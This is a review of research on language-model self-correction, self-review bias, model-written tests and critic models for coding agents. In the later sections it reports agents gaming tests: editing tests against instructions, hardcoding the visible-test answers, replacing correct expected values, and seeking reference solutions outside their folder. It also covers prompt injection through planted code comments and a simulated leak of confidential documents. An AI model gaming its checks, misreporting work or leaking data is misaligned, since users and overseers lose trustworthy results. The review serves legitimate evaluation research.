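In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested separately how well models find mistakes and how well they repair them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to simple puzzles and recorded the first wrong step in each. In one, the model was sorting four words alphabetically and dropped "hypochlorite" from the list in its fourth step. Human annotators without special training agreed almost perfectly on where such mistakes were.

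Five models had to name the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. The best, GPT-4, was right 52.9% of the time. When the researchers asked about each step instead of the whole solution, the models wrongly reported errors in many more of the sound solutions, probably because each extra question was another chance to do so.

To test repair, the researchers told PaLM 2 where its mistake was and had it replace that step with a different one, then continue to a new answer. Depending on the puzzle, this fixed 18 to 44% of the wrong answers and spoiled 0 to 11% of the right ones, since some solutions had reached the right answer despite a faulty step. Replacing a randomly chosen step instead fixed only 5 to 22% and spoiled 7 to 16%. Knowing where the mistake was therefore helped a lot, but PaLM 2 still failed to repair more than half of its wrong answers on every puzzle.

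Tyen and colleagues estimated that their repair method would be worthwhile on most of the puzzles once the reported location of the mistake was right about 60 to 70% of the time. None of the five models reached that accuracy on average in 2023. The locations could come from any source, including a failing test that points to a line of code.

### Newer models and tasks that are easy to check

Later studies are more favourable to self-correction, though some repeat the old faults. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces CorrectBench, which compares 11 self-correction methods on seven sets of questions. The methods that used no outside information had mixed results on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Accuracy averaged 72.7% on the first attempt. It rose to 77.0% with CoVe, in which the model writes questions to check its own answer, and fell to 67.5%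 with RCI, in which the model criticises and rewrites its answer. Reflexion without its usual tools lowered accuracy on arithmetic from 86.5% to 67.6%.

CorrectBench's largest gains came on GPQA, a set of science questions, where Self-Refine raised average accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would get about 25%. Initial accuracy below that level suggests a problem with the prompt or with how the researchers read the answers, and a review could recover the points lost to that problem without any better reasoning. Each question set also had only about 100 questions.

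On the three hardest sets in CorrectBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with CoVe corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and changed 7.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. Models that already reasoned at length gained little on average. Tie and colleagues suggest that these models had corrected most of the errors they could before giving their first answer.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), the newest test, used five models up to Gemini 3 Pro and included tasks chosen because their answers are easy to check. In the clearest case, SAT, the model has to set each variable in a long logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the formula piece by piece.

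The table shows results for two of the five models or model families on SAT, the open-ended questions from BBEH (a set of hard reasoning puzzles), and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), an expert-level test. The last two columns are calculated from the study's counts of changed answers.

| Model and task | First answer | After review | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
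| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 28.8% | 31.9% | 14% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH | 80.9% | 82.3% | 9% | under 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

These results contradict the strongest reading of the 2023 experiments. Newer models can improve some answers by rereading them, and they do so very reliably on SAT. On HLE, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke nearly as many right answers as it fixed wrong ones. Haiku's break rate there was 77%, but many of its few right answers were probably lucky guesses that it had no good reason to keep.

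Some models also revise their answers even when there is nothing to fix. In Codenames, a game in which one player gives a single-word clue to several target words, Haiku changed its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Stav and colleagues found no such pattern in the other models.

The study has two gaps that matter for coding agents. It included no programming tasks, and it didn't test whether the extra model calls would have helped more if used for independent attempts followed by a vote, which was the better use of them in 2023.

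The small gains for the strongest models may reflect the kind of mistakes they make. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* found that weaker models corrected a larger share of their errors than a stronger model did, by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes the explanation that stronger models already avoid shallow errors, so their remaining errors are deeper and harder to repair. The comparison involved only a few models, all now old.

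Reasoning models also correct themselves in ways a reader can't see. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers inserted errors into the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 models on arithmetic problems. In 55 to 78% of cases, the model gave the right final answer although the error stayed in its written reasoning. It corrected the error openly in fewer than 6%. Long and colleagues found that most rechecks only confirm earlier steps, but they were counting visible corrections, and such counts may understate how much these models correct.

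### The same mistake under another name

A model may overlook a mistake because it can't recognise it, or because the mistake appears in its own words. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by presenting identical errors in two places. One version of the test put a wrong statement, such as that 1 + 1 is 3, in the user's message. The other put it at the start of the model's own reply and let the model continue from there. The "blind spot" is the share of its ability to recover that a model loses when the error appears as its own:

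*blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's / accuracy when the error is the user's)*

The blind spot is the relative drop in how often a model reaches the right answer when the error is its own instead of a user's. A model that succeeds 80% of the time after a user's error and 20% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, and was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

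These models could often correct the error but didn't do so unprompted. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training data, because the examples that teach ordinary models to answer questions rarely include a mistake followed by its correction. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples with more such corrections cut its blind spot by 76.0%.

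Reasoning models, which learn from text containing many corrections, had only a small blind spot. Some were slightly better at correcting errors in their own replies than errors from other sources. Taken alone, these results would suggest that the problem is largely limited to older models.

However, the models hadn't made the errors in this test themselves. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of these. This is a minimum for how many of their own mistakes they could have caught, but it suggests that the 64.5% overstates how much changing the apparent author can help with a model's real mistakes.

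### Rating its own patch

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied code that the models had written themselves. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and changed only where the work appeared when the model judged it:

- In a new context, the user's message contained the patch and a request to rate it.
- In the previous-turn version, the patch appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating.
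- In the same-turn version, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply.

In the main test of correctness, the models wrote patches for SWE-bench tasks that a weaker model had failed, then rated their own patches for correctness on a ten-point scale. The benchmark's tests determined which patches were right. A useful reviewer should score passing patches higher than failing ones, whatever the exact scores.

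The researchers measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. A reviewer that rates at random scores 0.5, and one that always rates passing patches above failing ones scores 1.

When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new context, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared as GPT-5's earlier reply and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in one reply. This means GPT-5 misranked about 1 in 100 pairs of passing and failing patches in the new context and 11 in 100 in the same reply. The drop came mostly from failing patches, whose ratings rose more than those of passing patches.

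In a separate security test, the researchers planted comments in the code that were written to look like instructions from its maintainers. These comments led the models to write unsafe patches, such as ones that let an attacker run database commands. The researchers kept only the patches that followed the planted instructions and asked the models whether to approve them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when it appeared as the model's own work.

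Individual ratings sometimes reversed completely. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 leaked confidential documents by email. It sometimes rated the leak's risk 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but 0 when the same action appeared as its own. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

The bias was strongest when a model judged work it had actually produced. Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC was 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's patches, even if the conversation presented them as Claude's. A developer who tests a reviewer on other models' patches could therefore measure 0.99, then get 0.89 once the agent reviews its own work.

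Telling a model who wrote the patch had little effect on its risk ratings. In a new context, average ratings for the same unsafe patches usually stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Telling a model to treat the work as a stranger's is therefore a poor substitute for starting a new session. Authorship labels may matter more in other settings, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that they bias judges in both directions.

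Khullar and colleagues also varied how long Claude Sonnet 4 could think before it rated the security of its code, and found no consistent change in the bias. Tsui found that reasoning models have almost no blind spot, but on a different task, in which a model had to recover from a planted error and reach the right answer. Khullar and colleagues tested how a model rates its own finished work, which is what a coding agent does when it decides that its work is done.

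The experiments used short tasks in which the model took a single action. In a real session, an agent may edit and run code for hours, and the harness may compress the early part of the conversation to save space. The results don't show whether these conditions strengthen or weaken the bias. The bias also did not appear for every model in every setting. The AUROC of 0.99 is very high for a reviewer that ran nothing, so the patches in this test may have been unusually easy to tell apart.

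### Favouring familiar work

Even in a new session, a model may rate its own outputs above those of other models, a tendency researchers call self-preference. Studies of self-preference compare work by different authors, whereas Khullar and colleagues kept the work the same and changed its apparent author.

Models may favour their own answers because they rate predictable text highly, and their own text is usually predictable to them. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tests this on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, using a ratio that exceeds 1 when judges favour their own outputs. The ratio was still 1.48 among the outputs that each judge found most predictable, so predictability doesn't explain all of the bias. Among outputs that judges correctly identified as their own, the ratio was 1.88.

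Self-preference is easy to overestimate. A strong model may rank its own answer first because that answer is the best one, and a weak judge may pick its own wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes counting a judge as biased only if it prefers its own inferior answer more often than it prefers an equally poor answer from a model of similar ability.

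A model can appear to underrate its own answers by one measure and favor them by another. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, a GPT judge called Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than outside judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. Claude Opus ranked its own above 99.4%, but the outside judges also put Opus first. When the researchers compared each judge's ranking of its own answers with the outside judges' rankings, all the judges showed some self-preference.

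### Reviewing in a fresh session

If the conversation biases a reviewer, starting a new session should help it find more mistakes. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with 30 pieces of work that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in Korean: ten Python programs, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. For example, one error in a program that counts business days made Saturday a working day.

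The same model reviewed every piece under four conditions. A program compared the model's findings with the list of planted errors by location and wording. Precision is the share of findings that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors found. F1 combines the two into one score that is high only if both are high.

| Condition | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
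| Fresh session, with only the work | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| One review in the original session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the work and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the original session | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The first version of the paper reported that a fresh session given only the work beat all three alternatives. Song later found in the records that, in one of the three runs of the single self-review, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Since nobody could confirm that the model had produced those findings, Song excluded the run. Without it, the fresh session's lead over a single self-review was no longer statistically significant. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 26% of the time.

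After the revision, the fresh session still scored higher than a second review in the original session (p = 0.004), but the gap varied between runs. In the first run, the fresh session scored 37.2 and the second review 18.7. In the third, their scores were nearly equal, at 23.7 and 23.9.

The reviews also differed in language, with those in the original session written in Korean and those in the fresh sessions in English. English may have helped the model reason, but it may also have lowered the fresh sessions' scores, because the matching program compared their findings with descriptions in Korean. All the results come from one model.

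This experiment supports, at most, Song's narrower advice to use a fresh session for a second review. It doesn't establish that a fresh session is better than asking the agent once. It also doesn't directly test the bias that Khullar and colleagues found, because the errors were planted rather than made by the model.

The low recall may matter more to a user than the differences between conditions. The fresh session found about 41 of the 150 planted errors and the single self-review about 42, so both missed more than 70%. The fresh session also reported about three problems per piece of work that matched no planted error. Some of these may have been real faults, but a user would have to check each one to find out.

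### Reviewers without tools

Most of these experiments gave the reviewer only text. Khullar and colleagues had models rate patches without running them, and Song's method is to paste the work into a new session with a list of questions about it. A coding agent can usually run the code too. To find the error in the business-day program by reading, a reviewer has to know that Python numbers Saturday as 5 and notice that the code excludes only days numbered 6 or higher. A reviewer that can run the program can find the error by trying a Saturday, though it has to think of doing so. The result would be the same in the original session or a new one.

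## Experiments on tests as the source of feedback

Running code gives an agent evidence that it can't get by rereading the code, but a test provides external feedback only to the extent that its expected output comes from outside the agent.

### Trusted tests and the quality of the diagnosis

In the early experiments, models repaired code using tests that researchers already trusted. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, asked whether repairing a failed program was a better use of computing than writing a new one. A model wrote several programs for a problem and ran them on all of the problem's tests. If every program failed, the model explained each error and wrote repaired versions. The researchers compared the result with having the model write the same total number of programs from scratch. The same tests also decided the final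 score, so a false pass was impossible by definition.

The models tested (Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) are now old, and the gains from repair were small. On APPS, a set of programming puzzles and contest problems, GPT-4 did better when it started from more programs than when it repaired a few repeatedly. When it wrote ten programs and repaired each one once, it did 1.05 times as well as when it only wrote new programs. When it wrote two programs and repaired each one ten times, it did 0.97 times as well.

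A failing test shows that a program is wrong, but the model still has to work out why, and this diagnosis was the main obstacle. Olausson and colleagues asked 16 people to explain what was wrong with 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, then had GPT-4 attempt repairs using their explanations. It succeeded 52.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% when it used its own explanations. On the hardest problems, the figures were 14.7% and 3.7%. GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, and the people's in 7 of 80. The people sometimes wrote that they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did.

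### Tests written after the code

A user's request rarely comes with a complete set of trusted tests, so agents often write their own. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) examines whether it matters if the model has already written the program when it writes the tests. Five models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrote ten programs for each task in three benchmarks of Python problems. The researchers kept programs that ran but gave wrong outputs, dropped those that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests, and chose the hardest remaining fault for each task.

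Each model then wrote tests in two settings. In one, the conversation contained the task and the faulty program, presented as the model's own reply. In the other, the model started a new session with only the task description. A fault counted as detected if at least one test failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's correct solution.

Tests written after the faulty program detected about 14% of the faults, and tests written from the description alone detected 25%. The difference appeared in all five models and ranged from 7.9 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 17.7 for GPT-4.1-mini.

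The two settings differ both in the conversation and in whether the model sees the code, but another comparison suggests that the code matters more. When models started a new session with the description and the faulty program, their fault detection rate was still 13.2 points lower on average than with the description alone. The rate fell only another 1.9 points when they had just the faulty program, so the models seem to have relied mainly on the code once they could see it.

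Claude Haiku wrote 7,789 tests when it saw the code and had to verify its own tests, and 4,374 when it worked from the description alone, but the smaller set detected more faults. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor coverage (the share of a program's lines that the tests run) closed the gap in fault detection.

The log pattern shows how a test can run faulty code without exposing the fault. Suppose the agent has saved the pattern that requires the IP address to come first, and tests it on `2026-03-14 login from 10.0.0.7`. An agent that can see the pattern could easily conclude that the line shouldn't match, and write "nothing" as the expected output. The pattern returns nothing, so the test passes. An agent that saw only the user's request would be more likely to expect the date, and its test would fail.

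A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from a correct one, and detects the fault only if the test's expected output is also right. Tests written from the description often triggered fewer faults than the other tests but detected more. This suggests that their expected outputs were correct more often, although Konstantinou and colleagues didn't measure that directly.

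Writing tests first therefore helps only modestly. Suppose an agent gets 80% of its programs right, its mistakes are as hard to detect as those in the experiment, and its tests never reject a correct program. Passing the tests would raise the chance that a program is right to 82% if the agent wrote them after the code, and to 84% if it wrote them from the description. Both figures would be higher if the mistakes were easier to detect. The experiment used only short tasks, and it didn't measure how often the tests reject correct programs.

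In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap between triggering faults and detecting them. They collected 6,066 hard faults from the same five models, where a fault counted as hard if fewer than a quarter of the available tests could trigger it. Model-written test suites, selected for high coverage or a similar measure of thoroughness, triggered 32 to 39% of these faults on average but detected only 1 to 2%.

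The researchers then hid the faulty code, gave the model inputs known to trigger the fault, and had it rewrite the expected outputs from the task description. Detection improved by an average of 6.6 percentage points. The best result was a rise from 1% to 28.6%, for GPT-5-mini's faults on one benchmark. The original suites had triggered 77% of those faults, so the corrected suites detected little more than a third of the faults that their inputs could have exposed.

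The 28.6% figure is a rough guide at best. Half of the programs in the initial pool came from deliberately vague or incomplete descriptions, so some faults may have occurred because the model lacked information. The improvement also appeared only in suites selected by mutation testing, which plants small artificial faults and keeps the tests that expose them. Detection didn't change in suites selected for coverage. Hamidi and colleagues attribute this to having changed only the expected outputs, but they also changed only the expected outputs in the suites that improved.

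### How agents' checks missed wrong results

In finite element analysis, engineers divide an object into small pieces to calculate how it bends or stretches. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) had newer models write programs for 17 such tasks. Six of the models wrote code both in a single reply and as agents that could run and revise it.

Running code clearly helped. DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded in 32.9% of attempts when limited to a single reply and 65.9% with the simpler of two harnesses. Among the 102 combinations of six models and 17 tasks, this harness increased the number of successes in 41 and reduced it in 12. The agents had no trusted tests, so most of their feedback came from checks they designed themselves.

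Hamdi and colleagues then examined all 249 cases in which an agent submitted a program that failed the benchmark. Language models sorted the weaknesses in the agents' checks into six types, and a case could have more than one.

| Weakness in the check | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It left out important cases | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a program only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
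| It confirmed only general properties | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took the symmetry of a matrix, among other properties, as confirmation that its method was correct |
| It shared an error with the code | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material property in the same way in its program and its expected results |
| The agent changed the test or reinterpreted its result to fit the code | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with a calculation that matched its wrong output |
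| The agent edited the code after the last test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna changed a formula after its tests had passed and submitted a program that gave impossible values |
| It tolerated errors that were too large | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the movement it was measuring, so a result of zero would have passed |

Konstantinou and colleagues studied errors shared by the code and the tests, but here such errors were less common than poor choices of what to test. An agent can avoid some of these weaknesses without an outside judge, by trying a distorted shape or rerunning its tests after the last edit. Correcting a misread material property requires someone or something that reads the description differently.

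The percentages cover only programs that turned out to be wrong, so they don't measure how often the agents' tests prevented a mistake. The classification is also uncertain, because the three models that first judged each case agreed completely on 104 of the 249. A fourth model settled the rest.

These failures led Hamdi and colleagues to separate testing from coding. GPT-6 Astra wrote the program and Claude Fable 5.1 tested it. The tester could read the task description and run the compiled program, but it couldn't see the source code or the coder's conversation. Only the tester could approve the submission. It approved a program in all 85 runs, and six of these programs were wrong. When the models swapped roles, ten of 85 were wrong.

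In one run with the roles swapped, Fable's program matched a known solution almost exactly, but Astra found errors with other loads and shapes. One of Astra's tests moved the whole boundary of an object by the same amount. Under basic physics, every point inside should move equally, so Astra could work out the expected result without seeing Fable's code. An interior point ended up in the wrong place, and Fable traced the error to an incorrect derivative. The corrected program passed the benchmark.

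The pair with Astra as coder had an estimated 88.8% chance of getting a task right three times in a row, compared with 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable when each worked alone and answered in a single reply. The experiment did not test either model alone as an agent that could run code, so some of the gain may come from running and revising the program rather than from having a separate tester.

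### When the model has already seen the fix

*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result in favour of model-written tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote tests for 29 real bugs from open-source Python projects. Its tests detected 20 of the bugs (69%), while the projects' existing human-written tests detected five (17.2%). To count as detecting a bug, a test had to fail on the faulty version and pass on the correct one, as in the study by Konstantinou and colleagues.

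The model had a large advantage because it received a description of the bug and the code change that fixed it. The developers had written their tests before the bug was known, or independently of it. Their tests were also at a disadvantage because bugs recorded in a project's history have often slipped past the existing tests. Vathana and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the abilities of models and people would require human testers with the same information.

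This result is consistent with the low detection rates above. A model that sees faulty code tends to treat the faulty behaviour as correct, while one that sees the fix can infer the correct behaviour from it. If someone tells the agent that some log lines put the date first and shows it a corrected pattern, it can easily write a test that the old pattern fails. Such tests help prevent a known bug from returning, but they don't show that the agent would have found the bug on its own.

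The model's tests detected four times as many bugs as the human tests, but their line coverage was only slightly higher, at 88.5% compared with 84.8%. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examined over 100,000 tests that 11 models had written for real Java projects. Coverage was useful for comparing models when the code they saw had no bugs, but became unreliable when the code contained the bug they were supposed to find. A test that runs a faulty line and expects the faulty result still adds to coverage.

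### Tests the agent can see

Many projects already have tests that the agent can run as it works. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much passing such tests overstates the quality of the code.

 

Agents received 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a parser for a common data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000 lines). The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests check them in combination. For a database, the visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups one at a time, while a hidden test may require all three in one query.

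Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but far fewer of the hidden ones. For Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, the gap in pass rates was 43 to 48 percentage points. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so current models may do better than those in the study.

The worst gaps grew with the size of the task. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code length, though the fit was weak (R² = 0.21).

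Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", but when they inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had built features that worked separately but failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code that grouped rows couldn't find columns from a joined table.

In at least one clear exploit, an agent that was supposed to build a compiler stored the answers to the visible tests instead. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software that chose between versions compared only their visible scores, so it kept the one with the stored answers.

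Adding visible tests that combined features had mixed results. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, though with only 11 hidden tests, that is a difference of about three tests. On the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. Better tests can help an agent find a problem it can solve, but they don't make a hard problem easier.

Self-review was not a reliable remedy either. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which models reviewed their work for signs of exploitation whenever the visible score reached a new high. The share of runs that improved the visible score without improving the real result fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on code for graphics processors, but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of optimisation problems.

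Even a large test suite written by people can have a gap. Another C compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision, passed a public suite of more than 900 test programs but passed 83.3% of SpecBench's hidden tests for compilers. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. The public suite could not reveal failures of this kind because it tested only valid programs.

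### Tests the agent can change

An agent that can edit a test, or write code that treats the test as a special case, can pass without doing the task. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often this happens by altering tests from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench to contradict the task description. In one example, the correct answer is 2 and the altered test expects 3. The prompt told the agent to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed, so any pass meant that the agent had broken its instructions.

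GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of LiveCodeBench's shorter tasks with one wrong expected value. Some agents mostly edited the tests, while others also found ways to satisfy them without meeting the description.

Zhong and colleagues tried several ways to reduce these passes:

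- Hiding the tests reduced them to nearly zero, but also made the agents worse at the original, unaltered tasks.
- Making the tests read-only helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly edited tests. It didn't prevent other workarounds.
- Letting the agent stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate on contradictory SWE-bench tests from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1.
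- Stricter wording cut GPT-5's rate on contradictory LiveCodeBench tests from 92% to 1%. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%.

When agents could resubmit after a failure, their average success on the original SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but their pass rate on contradictory tests, where passing is undesirable, also rose from 33% to 38%.

The experiment is deliberately extreme, since most tests in a real project don't contradict the request. Changing a faulty test can also be reasonable, as it probably was for the MiniMax agent on the log task.

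The models in ImpossibleBench date from 2025, but newer ones still exploit tests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested. METR's estimate of how long a task the model can handle ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. In preliminary runs of the finite element study, agents tried to find the reference solutions outside their working folder, so Hamdi and colleagues isolated the agents from those files.

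### When a test counts as outside evidence

Whether a test is outside evidence depends more on where its expected output came from than on who wrote the test. The expected output comes from outside the agent when the agent writes a test around an example in the user's request, or compares a faster function with the old version it replaces. A test by a different model is less independent than it looks if that model took the expected output from the faulty code.

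The agent must also be unable to change the test or how the harness runs it. Reading the test is less serious than editing it. The table applies these conditions to possible tests on the log pattern.

| Test | Source of the expected dates | Who can change it | Is a pass outside evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines the agent writes after the pattern | The pattern and the agent's reading of the request | The agent | No |
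| Lines the agent writes before the pattern | The agent's reading of the request | The agent | No, but the test may catch slips in the pattern |
| Lines a second model writes from the request alone | The second model's reading of the request | Whoever configures the harness | Yes, though both models may misread the request in the same way |
| Real lines the user has labelled, which the agent can read but not edit | The user | The user | Yes, but weaker once the agent has fitted the pattern to them |
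| Real lines the user has labelled and hidden | The user | The user | Yes, for the kinds of line they include |

A harness can enforce part of this with little effort. Before it accepts the work, it can restore the original test files, which would undo any edits to them, and run them on the exact version the agent submits, which would catch code that the agent broke after its last test run. These steps would not help if all the labelled lines put the IP address first.

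## Experiments that vary who reviews the code

When a second model reviews an agent's work, several things usually change at once. The reviewer hasn't seen the agent's conversation, it may be a different or stronger model, it may be able to run the code, and the review uses extra compute. Any of these could explain an improvement from adding a reviewer.

### How a separate critic works

Zhang and colleagues compared 17 ways for a harness to get an agent's work checked. Thirteen are prompts to the agent itself: opening instructions, reminders and completion gates. In the other four, the harness starts a critic when the agent tries to finish.

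The critic is a cheap model, Qwen3.7-Plus, in a fresh context. It receives the task and the agent's changes, and it works in the same sandbox, the isolated computer that holds the agent's files. It can run commands there but may not edit the agent's work. Its instructions set out three steps:

1. List every requirement of the task, weighted from 1 to 3, and include the one that a wrong but plausible solution would most likely miss.
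2. Test each requirement by running the real program, and work out the expected result from the task description instead of from the agent's code.
3. Return a verdict, with the command and output that support it, and describe any gap for the agent to close.

If the critic objects, the harness passes the critic's findings to the agent, which revises the work. In the standard version, the harness then accepts the agent's next submission without having the critic review it.

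The four critic designs combine two choices. A "task-first" critic draws its list from the task alone, while a "claim-guided" critic also tries to disprove what the agent believed about its work. Each kind sees either only the agent's changes or the whole trajectory, including the agent's reasoning and commands.

In one case, a critic found an error that the agent had missed. Qwen3.7-Max had to rewrite a program from COBOL, an old business programming language, in Python, so that both versions produced identical files. After the agent reported success, the critic ran both programs on a transaction that took an account balance below zero. The COBOL program stored the balance in a ten-digit field with no room for a sign, so it wrote 1999998820. The Python version wrote -1999998820, which made the file one character too long. The agent reproduced the difference, corrected the number format and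 passed the grader. In a run without a critic, the same model compared the two programs on other transactions, found no difference and failed.

Even when the critic finds a real bug, the agent may not fix it. On another task, the critic confirmed that GLM-5.2's program didn't finish cleaning up after a user cancelled it, but the agent reached its 45-minute limit before fixing the problem.

### Gains and costs of the 17 designs

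Zhang and colleagues tested the designs with seven coding models on selected tasks from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. With no added checking, the models solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks. The table shows how many percentage points each design added. A "system" message comes from the harness, and a "user" message looks as if the user wrote it. An "automated" message uses the user's channel but is labeled as automatic.

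| Kind | Design | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening instruction | In the system prompt | +3.3 | +3.9 |
| | In the user's request | +1.2 | −1.1 |
| Reminder | Every third turn, system | +3.8 | +3.1 |
| | After each edit, system | +3.5 | +3.6 |
| | After each edit, user | +5.4 | −0.3 |
| Completion gate | Reread the changes, automated | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| | Run and check, automated | +2.6 | −0.5 |
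| | Run and check, system | +4.5 | +1.5 |
| | Reject the work, automated | +4.0 | +5.3 |
| | Reject the work, user | +2.1 | +4.1 |
| | Recheck, user | +4.1 | −0.3 |
| | Recheck, user, with early trigger | +4.8 | +4.1 |
| | Reject the work, user, with early trigger | +6.0 | +6.2 |
| Separate critic | Claim-guided, sees changes | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| | Task-first, sees changes | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| | Claim-guided, sees trajectory | +8.4 | +6.1 |
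| | Task-first, sees trajectory | +9.5 | +3.9 |

Instructions and reminders added little to the cost of runs, and on SWE-bench they lowered it slightly. The gates that reject the work raised the cost to 1.60–1.76 times the baseline on Terminal-Bench and 1.48–1.56 times on SWE-bench. With a critic, the cost was 1.13–1.25 times the baseline on Terminal-Bench and 1.00–1.04 times on SWE-bench, including the agent's revisions.

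The difference in cost comes largely from which model does the extra work. After a rejection in the user's name, a typical agent took another 12 to 19 steps, all at the main model's price. The critic's output cost $1.19 per million tokens (the units of text that models process), compared with $5.37 for Qwen3.7-Max. The critic would be less cost-effective if it were as expensive as the agent.

On Terminal-Bench, the critics were also more accurate than the gates. The task-first critic that saw the trajectory improved all seven models, by 4.8 to 15.5 points. On SWE-bench, the best critic and the best gate added nearly the same amount, 6.6 and 6.2 points, and much of the critics' gain came from one model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, which improved by 13.8 to 20.7 points with a critic. The other six models improved by an average of only 1.9 to 4.8 points with the critics, compared with 6.7 points with the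 best gate. The main reason to prefer the critic on SWE-bench is therefore its lower cost.

The third test, VisualBench, has 18 tasks such as building a playable game or an animated poster. Human raters compared pairs of results, one from a checked run and one from an unchecked run, without knowing which was which. The score is the percentage of comparisons the checked version won minus the percentage it lost. It was −3.2 for both an opening instruction and a reminder, +2.7 for a gate, and between +13.2 and +23.8 for the critics. Much of the gain again came from one model, Qwen3.8-Max, which scored between +71 and +92 with a critic. The other six models averaged between about +4 and +13.

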